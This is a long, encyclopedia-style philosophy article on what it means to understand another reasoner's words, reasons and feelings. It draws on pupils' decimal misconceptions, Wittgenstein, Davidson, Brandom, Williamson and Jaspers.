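# Understanding another reasoning agent: its words, its reasons and what explanations of it provide

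## What there is to understand in another reasoner

Understanding another reasoner means grasping why a person, or any other agent that draws conclusions, thinks or acts as it does. Several branches of philosophy study this, chiefly the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of action and the philosophy of history. Philosophers disagree about what such understanding requires and whether it differs in kind from understanding an engine or a volcano. They also use the word "understanding" for several achievements that usually occur together but can occur separately.

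A pupil who says that 0.45 is greater than 0.6 "because 45 is greater than 6" is making a common mistake. Stacey (2005), in *Travelling the Road to Expertise*, followed 3,204 Australian pupils in Grades 4 to 10. They took a test up to seven times, circling the larger number in each of 30 pairs of decimals. Some pupils read the digits after the point as a whole number of parts and ignore the size of the parts, so they think 4.63 is greater than 4.8 because 63 is more than 8. According to the University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions*, most younger pupils take the longer decimal to be the larger, though the habit soon fades.

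Someone who hears the pupil might grasp what her sentence means, that she believes it, or what her reason is. The listener might also see how that reason could seem good, know what caused the belief (she learned whole numbers first), or know how she feels about it. A listener can grasp any one of these without grasping all the others.

A listener who knows what a pupil's words mean and what she has said, but not why she said it, has parsed her. The listener may still not know what she believes, since she may be reading out a classmate's answer. Conversely, a teacher who sees a pupil circle the longer decimal in pair after pair can usually tell what she believes without hearing her speak. But the teacher can be wrong. Stacey found pupils who can put decimals in order yet reverse every answer, perhaps because they think decimals are less than zero.

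We can't infer her reason from her belief, because pupils reach the same answer by different routes. Some pick the longer numeral, as the University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* explains, and so rank 0.021 above 0.21. Others compare the decimal parts as whole numbers and take 0.21 and 0.0021 to be equal. Stacey describes a more sophisticated group who read 0.81 as 81 tenths and 0.081 as 81 hundredths. All of these pupils would put 0.45 above 0.6. Pupils can also give correct answers for bad reasons. Ricardo, a case in the University of Melbourne's *Denominator Focussed Thinking*, believes that any number of tenths is greater than any number of hundredths. He would correctly put 0.6 above 0.45, but he would also put 0.1 above 0.24.

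The pupil with 0.45 has at least stated her reason, but a teacher can believe that she means it and still not see why 45 should matter. Her reason could look good because her method works whenever two decimals have the same length. For example, it correctly ranks 0.62 above 0.45. It is also one step short of a correct method that Stacey lists among the experts' rules, which is to add zeros until the lengths match and then compare the digits as whole numbers, here 45 with 60. But a teacher could work all this out without knowing whether any particular pupil thinks this way.

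Knowing what causes a belief is also different from knowing the belief itself. The University of Melbourne's *Whole Number thinking* describes Caitlin, a pupil who treats the decimal part as another whole number. Lessons that mostly use decimals of equal length do nothing to challenge her. A researcher could know that a whole class had such lessons without knowing what any one child thinks. A stranger who marks Caitlin's test may diagnose her error without knowing that she is proud of her answer, which her best friend may see without understanding anything about decimals.

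A marker could predict which numbers a pupil will circle and still be wrong about why. Stacey's marking scheme sorts pupils into 11 codes by their pattern of answers. Of those who retook the test after one semester, 56% got the same code, which is fairly stable given how much one would expect them to learn in that time. But several ways of thinking often produce the same code, so a pupil's code may not show how she reasoned.

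### Reasons and inference

The phrase "her reason" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three questions: what favours an action, what considerations the agent acts on, and what explains the action. The entry is mainly about action, but the distinctions also apply to belief.

A normative reason is a consideration that really does support a belief or action. That 0.6 is six tenths, while 0.45 is four tenths and five hundredths, is a normative reason to believe that 0.6 is greater. It counts against the pupil's answer. (Some philosophers hold that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if it lies within her perspective, for instance because she knows it or could know it. Others let all the relevant facts count.)

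A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent believes or acts, whether or not it is a good one. The pupil's motivating reason is that 45 is greater than 6. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* notes that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls these "operative reasons".

An explanatory reason is any fact that helps to explain why the agent believes or acts as she does, including causes she would not recognise as her reasons. One example is the fact that the pupil learned whole numbers first. She would be unlikely to offer it in defence of her answer, and she might well begin to doubt the answer if someone pointed it out.

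One consideration can be a motivating, normative and explanatory reason at once. If a classmate believes that 0.6 is greater than 0.45 because six tenths exceed four tenths and five hundredths, that fact is the classmate's reason for the belief, and it also supports and explains the belief. The three reasons can differ when the reasoner is mistaken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes in it, and there is no normative reason for the killing.

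Unlike Othello's consideration, which is false, the pupil's is true, since 45 is greater than 6, but it doesn't support her conclusion. One could correct Othello by giving him a fact about Desdemona, but disputing the pupil's premise wouldn't help, because her mistake is about what the premise shows. Othello is thinking about what Desdemona has done and the pupil is thinking about numbers, so neither is thinking about their own beliefs. This is one reason few philosophers now hold that motivating reasons are the agent's own mental states.

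The pupil also made an inference, which is a move from some beliefs to another on the basis of the first. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives an everyday example. Someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, combines this with the knowledge that rain leaves the streets wet, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. The inference is quick and nearly automatic, but it is still something the person does.

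Logicians often use "inference" to mean an argument, a set of premises with a conclusion. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) is interested instead in the psychological transition that makes one judgment the thinker's reason for another. This transition counts as inference even when it is unjustified, so the pupil is inferring, though badly.

One belief can help cause another without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, on what it takes to hold a belief for a reason, gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg, and then believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia is part of the cause of his belief about his leg, but not part of his reason for it. Philosophers dispute what inference requires beyond causation. One proposal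 is that the thinker must see the first belief as supporting the second. McHugh and Way (2016) deny that this is necessary in *Against the Taking Condition*.

### Understanding and knowing

A colleague might tell the pupil's teacher, "She thinks so because she treats decimals like whole numbers." The explanation is true, the teacher believes it, and the colleague is reliable, so the teacher now knows why the pupil gave her answer, but many philosophers would say the teacher may not yet understand why.

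The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) presents understanding as concerned with how one thing depends on another. A person can know a single fact without understanding it in this way, as when they see through the window that it is raining but don't know why. The entry discusses the philosopher Alison Hills, who in 2016 described what understanding adds to knowledge as "cognitive control". In her example, I can accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a vague sense of how the two claims are related. To understand why it is right, I must be able to use that relationship, for instance to draw further conclusions.

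The natural test for the teacher is a series of "what if" questions. If the pupil had to compare 4.7 with 4.08, she would choose 4.08, since 8 is more than 7. If she were asked what number comes after 4.9, she would probably say 4.10, meaning four wholes and ten parts. If someone wrote 0.6 as 0.60, the number would be the same, but her answer should flip if she is comparing the digits as whole numbers, because 60 is more than 45. A teacher who can work these out understands how the pupil's answers depend on the way she reads a numeral. A teacher who has only the colleague's sentence may be unable to answer even the first question. The questions also help to tell pupils apart, since some children in Stacey's test favour long decimals but know that the 0 in 4.08 makes the decimal part small, so they get that pair right.

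Not everyone accepts that this makes understanding a special state. Sullivan, in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, grants that understanding why something is so involves abilities such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, but argues that ordinary knowledge involves abilities of the same kind. Morita replies that this confuses the abilities a person uses to know something with those a person acquires by understanding why it is so. The dispute is about how to classify understanding, and it doesn't affect the practical difference between the teacher who can answer the questions and the one who cannot.

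Philosophers also disagree about how much a person must grasp to understand something. Bradford Skow holds that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it turned red, if they have no idea how acid does that. Stephen Grimm objects that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People chopping onions understand why their eyes are watering, he argues, though few know the chemistry. It seems most reasonable to treat understanding as a matter of degree. The teacher can understand the child's answer quite well without a theory of the child's memory or brain.

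Myles Burnyeat, writing on ancient philosophy, thought that a speaker cannot pass understanding on by telling, as they can with knowledge. Yet telling seems to be enough in easy cases, as when a friend explains being late with the word "traffic". This seems to work because the hearer already has the concepts that the explanation needs. A teacher who knows place value may need only the colleague's one sentence to understand, while a listener who has never learned decimals gets very little from it.

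The listener may not notice the gap, either, because feeling that one understands something is weak evidence that one does. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly wrong.

### One belief and a whole person

Understanding the pupil herself is a much larger task than understanding this one belief. In Frederick Beiser's summary, the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) held that we understand an episode in a person's life only when we see the part it plays in realising that person's basic values. By that measure, someone who has fully explained the answer about 0.45 knows next to nothing about the child who gave it. Conversely, her mother may know her better than anyone does and still find the answer baffling.

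Adult decisions often fall somewhere in between. Grimm (2016), in *Why Study History?*, gives the example of Alexander's invasion of India in 326 BC. A historian can explain it by saying that Alexander wanted to reach the ends of the world and the Great Outer Sea, and believed the invasion would take him there. That makes the decision intelligible but doesn't explain why anyone would want such a thing so badly. Peter Winch, a philosopher of social science, doubted that one can even describe behaviour correctly in isolation. To say what a medieval knight is doing when he prays, one may need to understand his ideas of honour, duty and salvation. The pupil's belief requires far less background, mainly counting and place value, which is partly why it is a convenient example.

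Dilthey also drew a broader distinction between the natural sciences and human sciences such as history, which centre on lived experience. In its strongest version, which Isaiah Berlin attributed to Dilthey among others, we can learn facts about a stone but cannot understand it, because it has no inner life. The sociologist Max Weber wanted a single science to interpret what people mean by their actions and to explain those actions causally. The historian and philosopher R. G. Collingwood held that historians must rethink the thoughts of the people they study. Grimm objects that the two kinds of inquiry are continuous. Scientists do understand volcanoes and cells, by grasping how the parts depend on one another, and historians understand actions in the same way, since actions depend partly on reasons. Positivist critics had earlier complained that people who try to enter another mind too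 easily project their own concerns onto it. The humanistic side answers that a psychologist could plot every connection among Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, desires, hopes and fears and still miss how the world looked to him. A teacher might likewise chart how the pupil's answers depend on comparing 45 with 6 and still find the comparison senseless, and the two sides would disagree about how much that teacher has left to understand.

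## Understanding an agent's words

A teacher can parse everything the pupil says about 0.45 and still be baffled by it. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) thought a traveller could be in this position with a whole people. In *Philosophy of Psychology*, a set of late remarks that his editors print with the *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines someone who arrives in a country with entirely strange traditions and masters the language, but still does not understand the inhabitants. The trouble is not that the traveller can't tell what they are saying to themselves. "We can't find our feet with them," Wittgenstein writes. Two remarks later he adds, "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it."

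These cases suggest that someone can understand a speaker's words without understanding the speaker. But there is also an argument that understanding the words requires some understanding of the speaker, because nobody can tell what a person's words mean without some idea of the reasons behind them.

### Knowing the words but not the speaker

Readers disagree about Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Some have taken it as a claim about animals, and zoologists who find big cats easy to read have objected to it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought it meant that a lion's life is too remote from ours for its noises to count as speech. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, argues that both readings ignore the surrounding remarks. Wittgenstein wrote that we could not understand the lion, not that we could not understand its language, and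 in an earlier manuscript he added that the lion becomes an enigma through its behaviour. He imagines the lion talking only to make its thoughts known. A male lion that takes over a pride, for example, may kill the previous male's cubs. Schroeder says we would find this no less strange if the lion announced it beforehand.

This lion, though, only says what he is going to do. If he added that he wanted the females to bear his own cubs sooner, a listener might begin to understand why. So the example shows that a commentary on one's own behaviour can leave a listener baffled, but it doesn't rule out that the lion could say something that would help.

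Sometimes we don't understand a person even when he sincerely tells us what he wants. In *Understanding Others, Conceptual Know-How and Social World*, Clot-Goudard (2024) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who says "I want a saucer of mud." We know what he wants and have no reason to doubt him, but we don't understand him until we learn what he thinks is good about having a saucer of mud. Clot-Goudard adds that we must also be able to recognise it as a good, and no amount of information about the man guarantees that.

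Wittgenstein denied that we would understand such people if we could look inside their minds, remarking that even God could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Schroeder illustrates this with chess. Suppose a man proposes a game, and his friend, who knows several regional versions, wonders which one he means. The man can answer at once, but he did not run through the rules in his head during the three seconds it took him to speak. Someone who watched everything passing through his mind then would not have found the answer.

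Schroeder draws the same conclusion about reasons. He holds that a person's reason is what they can honestly offer to explain and justify what they did. Often they did not say it to themselves beforehand, so someone listening to their inner monologue would miss it. This is a good objection to the idea that understanding someone is like overhearing their thoughts. Schroeder thinks it also shows that reasons are entirely separate from causes, but that is less clear, because a lasting belief can influence what people do without passing through their minds at the time.

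Wittgenstein allowed that access to another person's thoughts could help us understand him. In *Last Writings on the Philosophy of Psychology*, from §191, he says that if someone expressed everything within him, we still "wouldn't necessarily understand him". He then imagines a man who behaves as though complicated thoughts were going on in him, and who recites these thoughts to himself in a way an observer can follow. Wittgenstein grants that the man would then cease to be a riddle, and that the observer would understand his actions "in a certain sense", because he would see the trains of thought and how they lead to the actions.

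Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, quotes this passage as a warning against assuming that seeing puzzling people's hidden thoughts would make them clear. The passage does contain that warning, but the word "necessarily" allows for exceptions. The reciting man becomes intelligible because the observer sees how one thought leads to another and then to the deed. The lion gives his listeners no such connection, and neither does the man who wants mud.

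Being able to predict someone is no substitute for understanding them either. In the next remark, Wittgenstein describes a person who gets angry when we see no reason for it and stays calm when we are excited. He suggests that we might learn from experience to predict these reactions and still not understand the person. Schroeder's example is a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman, Mr Lambert, puts a bag over his head whenever he hears the word "mattress". His colleagues know how to make him do it and how to make him stop. The couple trying to buy a bed soon know it too, but his behaviour remains just as absurd.

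Sandis distinguishes understanding a person from understanding the meaning of their words. Much of his evidence comes from Wittgenstein's life. In 1949 Wittgenstein wrote to the economist Piero Sraffa, a friend with whom he had argued for years, that some people can hardly make themselves understood to each other. To see why, he said, one must think of the differences between their whole lives and not just of the few occasions on which they meet. Anscombe, who thought she knew Wittgenstein well, was "very sure" she did not understand him.

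Sandis acknowledges that these standards are demanding, and that we can understand someone to a greater or lesser degree, and in some respects but not others. I may fully understand your politics but not your taste in singers. He also describes a failure that lies between not understanding someone's words and not understanding the whole person. In the cartoon *Futurama*, two aliens watch an episode of the sitcom *Friends* and laugh at all the jokes, and then one asks why Ross, the largest friend, doesn't simply eat the other five. The aliens have followed the dialogue but have no sense of how it fits into the speakers' lives.

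Sandis goes further, saying that we cannot fully understand what a person has said without understanding why she said it. If this is also true of parsing, then a listener who doesn't understand a speaker's reasons has not fully parsed her words, and the traveller has not fully mastered the language.

### Understanding a speaker who talks nonsense

We may also sometimes understand a speaker whose words make no sense. Kállay (2012), in *Nonsense and the Ineffable*, points out that in everyday life people may speak incoherently and still make themselves understood. The philosophical example is Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). In remark 6.54, he says that anyone who understands him will finally recognise his propositions as nonsensical, and must then throw them away like a ladder after climbing it.

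Cora Diamond discusses this remark in an essay reprinted in Crary and Read (2000), *The New Wittgenstein*. She notices that Wittgenstein wrote "anyone who understands me" where a reader expects "anyone who understands them", and she takes the choice to be deliberate. If the propositions are nonsense, there is no such thing as understanding them, and a reader can hope to understand only their author.

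Diamond takes the word "nonsense" in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* strictly. She holds that a nonsensical sentence of philosophy has no hidden content and no more meaning than "piggly wiggle tiggle". She is replying to other interpreters, including Anscombe, who thought that some of the book's nonsensical sentences point towards truths that language cannot state.

This makes it hard to say what it could mean to understand the author. When Mary talks sense, we can report her thought in a sentence we understand, such as "Mary thinks that it will rain." We cannot do this when she talks nonsense, because "Mary thinks that piggly wiggle tiggle" is nonsense too. We could instead describe her from the outside, as someone who puts certain signs together and has certain images and feelings as she does so. But that leaves out her illusion that she is thinking something, which is what we wanted to understand.

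Diamond's solution is a special use of imagination. The listener lets himself feel the attraction of Mary's words and takes her nonsense for sense, as she does, while knowing that it is nonsense. Diamond accepts that the listener's reports of what he finds will also be nonsense, since he has to use Mary's words to give them. Diamond thinks Wittgenstein treats confused philosophers this way and asks his readers to do the same for him.

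McManus (2014), in *Austerity, Psychology, and the Intelligibility of Nonsense*, broadly sides with Diamond but thinks her appeal to imagination needs more explanation. We can imagine things that are false, or even contrary to the laws of nature, but it is much less obvious what imagination could do with gibberish. McManus cites another critic, Schönbaumsfeld, who asks what constrains the listener's imagining if the words have no content.

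Confused philosophy also seems to have a structure that gibberish lacks. Some readers can see which conclusion is supposed to come next while others are lost, and it is hard to say what the successful readers are following if the text has no meaning. McManus also notes that someone who reads only English needs a translation of the *Tractatus*, which Wittgenstein wrote in German, but nobody would think of translating "piggly wiggle tiggle". Kállay reports a related objection from Hacker, that if all the propositions in the *Tractatus* are equally nonsensical, any other nonsense should have served Wittgenstein just as well, and he need not have arranged and numbered them so carefully.

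McManus's solution is that philosophical nonsense usually comes from sliding between two uses of a word, each of which makes sense by itself. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice says she can see nobody on the road, and the White King envies her eyesight. A messenger then says that nobody walks much faster than he does. The King replies that this can't be so, or else Nobody would have arrived first. The King's conclusion would be valid if "Nobody" were a name, so readers can follow his reasoning and laugh at it. People make a similar slide when they say that time flows and then wonder where it flows to.

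If McManus is right, a listener can understand someone whose sentence has no settled meaning, but only if he understands words. He has to know what "nobody" ordinarily means, how names work, and that "nobody" looks like a name in a sentence. This knowledge gives him something to imagine, which makes Diamond's proposal more plausible. But needing it also limits the proposal, because he would have no basis for understanding a speaker who used only invented words with no connection to any others.

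### The argument that words need reasons

The case for thinking that nobody can grasp words without reasons comes mainly from two American philosophers, Donald Davidson (1917–2003) and Robert Brandom. Put together, their views suggest an argument along these lines:

1. To understand what a speaker says, a listener must know what her words mean.
2. The evidence for what her words mean is how she uses them, and above all which sentences she accepts in which circumstances.
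3. She accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, so the listener must settle her meanings and her beliefs together.
4. The listener cannot credit her with a belief in isolation, because a belief has its content partly through what supports it and what it supports.
5. So a listener who understands what she says must have some grasp of her reasons.

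Davidson argued that meanings and beliefs have to be settled together. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) he asked how someone could come to understand a language without a dictionary or a translator. His example is a German speaker, Kurt, who says "Es regnet". Davidson lets the interpreter begin with evidence of which sentences Kurt holds true and when, because an interpreter can often tell that a speaker accepts a sentence before knowing what it means.

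Suppose that the interpreter spends four days with Kurt, who is indoors by a window, and records the following.

| Day | What is happening outside | Kurt's attitude to "Es regnet" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | It is raining | Accepts it |
| Tuesday | It is dry | Rejects it |
| Wednesday | It is dry and windy | Rejects it |
| Thursday | It is dry, but a hidden sprinkler is wetting the window | Accepts it |

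The sentence may mean that it is raining, in which case Kurt wrongly believed on Thursday that it was. Or it may mean that drops are hitting the window, in which case he was right on all four days. Both explanations fit the record, so the interpreter can't choose a meaning without also choosing what Kurt believed on Thursday.

She could take Kurt outside and show him the sprinkler. If he now withdraws the sentence, that counts in favour of "it is raining", since he can still see that drops are hitting the window. But this test works only if she assumes that Kurt has noticed the sprinkler and treats it as a reason to change his mind. She could always save the other translation by giving him stranger beliefs, for instance that the drops have become an illusion. To rule such things out she needs some presumption that Kurt is mostly right and mostly consistent, which Davidson called charity.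 (How much charity a mistaken speaker deserves is a separate question.)

Davidson's interpreter is looking for a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence Kurt could utter. For example, "Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near him at that time. The theory has to derive these conditions from the parts of each sentence, so a guess about "regnet" must also work in "Es regnet nicht" and everywhere else Kurt uses the word.

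We can treat the pupil who says that 0.45 is greater than 0.6 in the same way. Perhaps by "greater" she means "longer when written down", in which case she is right. Her teacher can rule this out if the pupil also says that 6 is greater than 5, since both are one digit long. The teacher uses the pupil's other judgements to conclude that she means "greater" in the ordinary sense, and is therefore wrong about decimals.

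The example supports Davidson's claim about meaning and belief, but it also shows that the interpreter needs to know little about Kurt's reasons on any one day. On Monday he may have looked out of the window, heard drumming on the roof or had a call from a neighbour. She can translate his sentence correctly without knowing which. Thursday's reason mattered only because his answer that day did not fit the others.

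Another fair objection is that most listeners are not in the interpreter's position. Someone who grew up speaking German just hears that Kurt has said it is raining. Davidson thought that all understanding of another's speech involves radical interpretation, even between speakers of the same language, but his argument is stronger as an account of what would justify a translation than as a description of what happens when people talk.

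Brandom argues that a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he compares a person with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any human observer, but for Brandom it doesn't understand what it squawks, because it doesn't grasp what follows from the claim or what would be a reason for it. The human observer knows that a thing is red if it is scarlet, that a red thing is coloured, and that something red all over is not green. The parrot draws no such inferences, so it isn't making a claim when it responds to red things.

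According to Brandom, a speaker needs only enough practical mastery of these connections to count as making a claim, and the content of her claim can go beyond what she knows. For example, someone who calls a coin copper commits herself to its melting at a certain temperature, even if she has no idea what that temperature is. If speakers had to know all the connections, nobody would understand anything, and two people who disagreed about foxes would never mean the same thing by "fox".

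This mastery may involve more than inference. Clot-Goudard quotes Anscombe's suggestion that we would have no concept of length without some activity of measuring. On that view, someone who could recite every inference involving the word "metre" but had never compared the lengths of two things would lack part of the mastery. Brandom's account allows for this, since it also covers how speakers respond to what they see and how they act on what they accept. Either way, an utterance unconnected with anything else does not yet seem to be a claim.

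### Competent speakers who reject the obvious

A critic can test this by looking for a speaker who clearly understands some words but rejects what looks like the most basic connection between them. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson offers two such speakers in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). Peter and Stephen are native English speakers who refuse to accept the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". If understanding the word "every" required accepting anything in particular, it would presumably require accepting this sentence.

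Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" can be true only if there is at least one F, an old view that most logicians now reject. He also believes a conspiracy theory, which he found on the internet, that foxes do not exist and never have. He concludes that there are no vixens, and so that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

Stephen dismisses both opinions. His difficulty is with vagueness. Foxes evolved gradually from animals that were not foxes, so some female ancestors were borderline cases, and Stephen thinks it is neither true nor false that such an animal was a vixen. He uses the three-valued logic of the American logician Stephen Kleene, in which a sentence has the value 1 if it is true, 0 if it is false and ½ if it is neither. The value of "if p then q" is the larger of 1 − p and q. "If it is a vixen then it is a vixen" therefore has the value 1 for a clear vixen (the larger of 0 and 1)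 and for a creature that is clearly not a vixen (the larger of 1 and 0), but ½ for a borderline ancestor (the larger of ½ and ½). A sentence beginning with "every" takes the lowest value among its instances, so "Every vixen is a vixen" has the value ½ and Stephen declines to assert it.

Both men are probably wrong, but Williamson argues that their mistakes are about logic, foxes and vagueness, not about English. They learned "every" and "vixen" as everyone else did, and they use the words normally in conversation. Someone could talk to either of them for years without noticing anything odd, and if the subject came up, they would argue about it in ordinary English.

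A defender of the link between understanding and acceptance might say that Peter and Stephen still feel inclined to accept the sentence but have learned to resist. That may well be true at first, but the inclination could fade after years of practice, and it would be hard to name the day they stopped understanding "every". The defender could also say that they now use the word with private meanings. But Peter and other people take themselves to be disagreeing about whether the sentence is true, and they would have nothing to argue about if he had only changed the meaning of "every".

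Williamson also cites a real case, the American logician Vann McGee, who published *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* in 1985. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p". McGee's example comes from the 1980 American presidential election. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who had seen the polls had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it was not Reagan it would be Anderson. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But they should not have believed that, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win.

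Invented figures make the gap easier to see. Suppose Reagan had a 60% chance of winning, Carter 35% and Anderson 5%. The chance of a Republican victory was then 65%. Anderson wins in every outcome where a Republican other than Reagan wins. But Reagan had a 40% chance of losing, and Anderson wins in only an eighth of those outcomes, weighted by their chance.

Not everyone accepts the counterexample. On one view, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The conclusion is then true, because Reagan won, and it only sounds wrong to someone thinking about what would happen if he lost. Williamson does not need to take a side, because even if McGee is mistaken, he has thought harder about the word "if" than nearly anyone who uses it, and it isn't credible that he doesn't understand it.

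McGee's example involves a conditional with another conditional inside it, and he doesn't dispute modus ponens in simple cases such as "if it rained, the streets are wet". So one could still claim that anyone who understands "if" must accept the simple cases. But Peter and Stephen give us reason not to rely much on that claim, since "Every vixen is a vixen" looked just as secure. A clever enough theorist could probably find reasons to doubt some simple cases too.

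These cases show that there is no particular inference that every competent speaker must accept, but they leave open the weaker idea that every competent speaker must be able to handle a good many inferences, which may differ from one speaker to another. Peter rejects one sentence about vixens but would agree that a vixen is female and is not a badger. He reaches his strange conclusion by reasoning with "every" and "no" in ways that other people can follow. If he had no such abilities, his rejection of the sentence would not be a claim, just as the parrot's squawk is not.

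The argument from words to reasons therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its last step may suggest. To understand what a speaker says, a listener needs some grasp of what would count for and against it, but need not know the speaker's own reasons for it. For example, any English speaker can parse Peter's statement that it is false that every vixen is a vixen, but almost nobody would guess why he says it.

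Peter's reasons can still be evidence about his meaning. A listener who hears that remark may suspect that he is using the wrong word, just as the interpreter had to ask what "Es regnet" meant once Kurt had accepted it on a dry day. The suspicion goes away when Peter explains about the foxes. Sandis's claim that one cannot fully understand what someone has said without knowing why seems right about remarks as strange as this one, and also if "fully" includes seeing the point of saying it. But it is too strong as a general claim about understanding what people's words mean, since we understand strangers' remarks about the weather without knowing how they formed their opinions.

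A listener who heard both men refuse the sentence also couldn't tell from this that their reasons differ. Seeing a live fox might change Peter's mind, but Stephen already believes that foxes exist, so someone would have to persuade him by arguing about borderline cases.

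## Knowing how an agent feels and seeing its reasons

People who say they understand someone often mean that they know how the person feels, but this can mean several things. Schramme (2024), in *Empathy as a means to understand people*, gives the example of a restaurant guest who is angry at an obnoxious waiter. A man at the next table might catch her anger and start snapping at his own companion. He might know that she is angry. He might know from experience what such anger is like. Or he might see why anger fits her situation, because he heard what the waiter said.

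If the man only catches the guest's mood, he may think his own bad mood comes from his soup. If he arrives late, he can see that she is angry and remember what such anger is like, but not know what it is about. If he hears the waiter but can't see the guest, he knows that anger would be fitting, but not whether she is angry, since she may be amused instead.

Feeling what another person feels is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding them. Schramme points out that we can understand that someone who winces is in pain without feeling pain ourselves, and that we can empathise with a widow without feeling grief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of the idea that we understand people by reliving their experiences objected that a person can live through a series of events and still be unable to explain them. The same could be true of someone who relives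 another person's experiences.

Many philosophers think we infer other people's feelings from their behaviour, but Backström (2019), in *Philosophy of mind and/as the repression of interpersonal understanding*, argues that we see them. If all I saw was water running from your eyes, I might infer that you had been chopping onions, but I would have no reason to infer that you were sad. If I see that you are crying, I already see the emotion and don't need to infer it. This is convincing about open displays of feeling, though Backström acknowledges that people can hide or fake what they feel. He also lists anger, happiness, humiliation and despair among the things that tears can express, so someone who sees that a friend is crying may still need to find out which of these the friend feels.

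"Knowing what it is like" is also ambiguous. In *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue*, Grimm (2017) distinguishes the felt quality of an experience, such as the smell of cooking garlic, from what it would be like to have another person's cares, worries and hopes. He thinks the second matters more for understanding people. The man in the restaurant may know how anger feels and still be unable to imagine caring about cold soup.

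We can also ask whether a feeling fits the situation, but the answer may not satisfy everyone. Schramme notes that a stranger may easily understand the guest's anger, while a friend who knows how relaxed she usually is may struggle to. The stranger sees that the waiter deserved it, but the friend wants to know why she lost her temper this time.

### How one state of mind arises from another

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers (1883–1969) drew a related distinction for doctors trying to understand patients with mental illness. In static understanding, the psychiatrist pictures and describes a patient's conscious state without prejudging it (Häfner, 2015, *Descriptive psychopathology, phenomenology, and the legacy of Karl Jaspers*). In genetic understanding ("genetic" in the sense of genesis), the psychiatrist grasps how one state arises from another. Jaspers's examples are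 "how a man attacked should be angry, a betrayed lover jealous" (quoted in Gough, 2023, *Understanding understanding in psychiatry*).

Schramme describes a case from Moritz Geiger in which a sick person is crying and suddenly bursts into laughter. An observer can understand both the crying and the laughter, but not how the person got from one to the other. In Jaspers's terms, the observer has static understanding of both states but no genetic understanding of the change.

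Jaspers contrasted genetic understanding with causal explanation, which requires many observations and yields general rules. We don't need statistics to see why a man who has just been attacked is angry. But Hoerl (2013), in *Jaspers on explaining and understanding in psychiatry*, stresses that Jaspers did not think a connection must be real just because it seems self-evident. Jaspers's example was Friedrich Nietzsche's account of how people's awareness of their own weakness and suffering gives rise to moral demands and religions of redemption. This account may be convincing and still be false as a history of Christianity. Similarly, suicides peak in spring, even though it seems understandable that autumn should drive people to suicide. Jaspers's point was that autumn might still have done so in a particular case.

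Jaspers said that when a connection makes sense to us but we don't know that it is what happened, we have only an interpretation. The man in the restaurant has only an interpretation if he heard the waiter's remark and assumes that it explains the guest's anger. She may already have been furious about a message she had read on her phone ten minutes earlier.

Jaspers thought that genetic understanding fails for some delusions. Gough's examples are Cotard delusion, in which people believe that they are dead, and Capgras delusion, in which they believe that a perfect impostor has replaced their spouse. On Gough's reading, Jaspers held that no amount of empathy or questioning about a patient's life will reveal how such a belief arose, so psychiatrists should look to biology for the cause. But interpreters disagree about which kind of understanding fails. *Karl Jaspers on Delusion* (2012) argues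 that for Jaspers the original experience of delusion is beyond static understanding, not genetic understanding. On this reading, the problem is that we cannot picture the patient's experience at all, not that we cannot see what it leads to.

This difference matters for any reply to Jaspers. Suppose a man sees that his wife's every feature is right, but she feels like a stranger to him. If we can picture that, we can see how the thought that she is an impostor might occur to him. Hoerl mentions the psychologist Brendan Maher, who held a version of the view that delusions are reasonable responses to unusual experiences. That view helps explain why the man has the idea, but not why he keeps it when everyone who knows his wife tells him he is wrong. The philosopher John Campbell, whom Hoerl also discusses, thinks we should not expect every step to make sense. Illness can damage a person's rationality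 and still leave them with beliefs, and the causes of those beliefs need not be intelligible.

In *Meeting on a Level Playing Field*, another reply, written from a therapist's point of view, Schlimme (2021) argues that Jaspers's idea of delusion gets in the way of a proper encounter with people who have delusional convictions, and explores whether we could understand these convictions as worldviews. Jaspers distinguished delusions from worldviews, but Gough reports that he also thought all worldviews are partly pathological, because people retreat into them for security. If so, delusions may be more like ordinary outlooks than he supposed.

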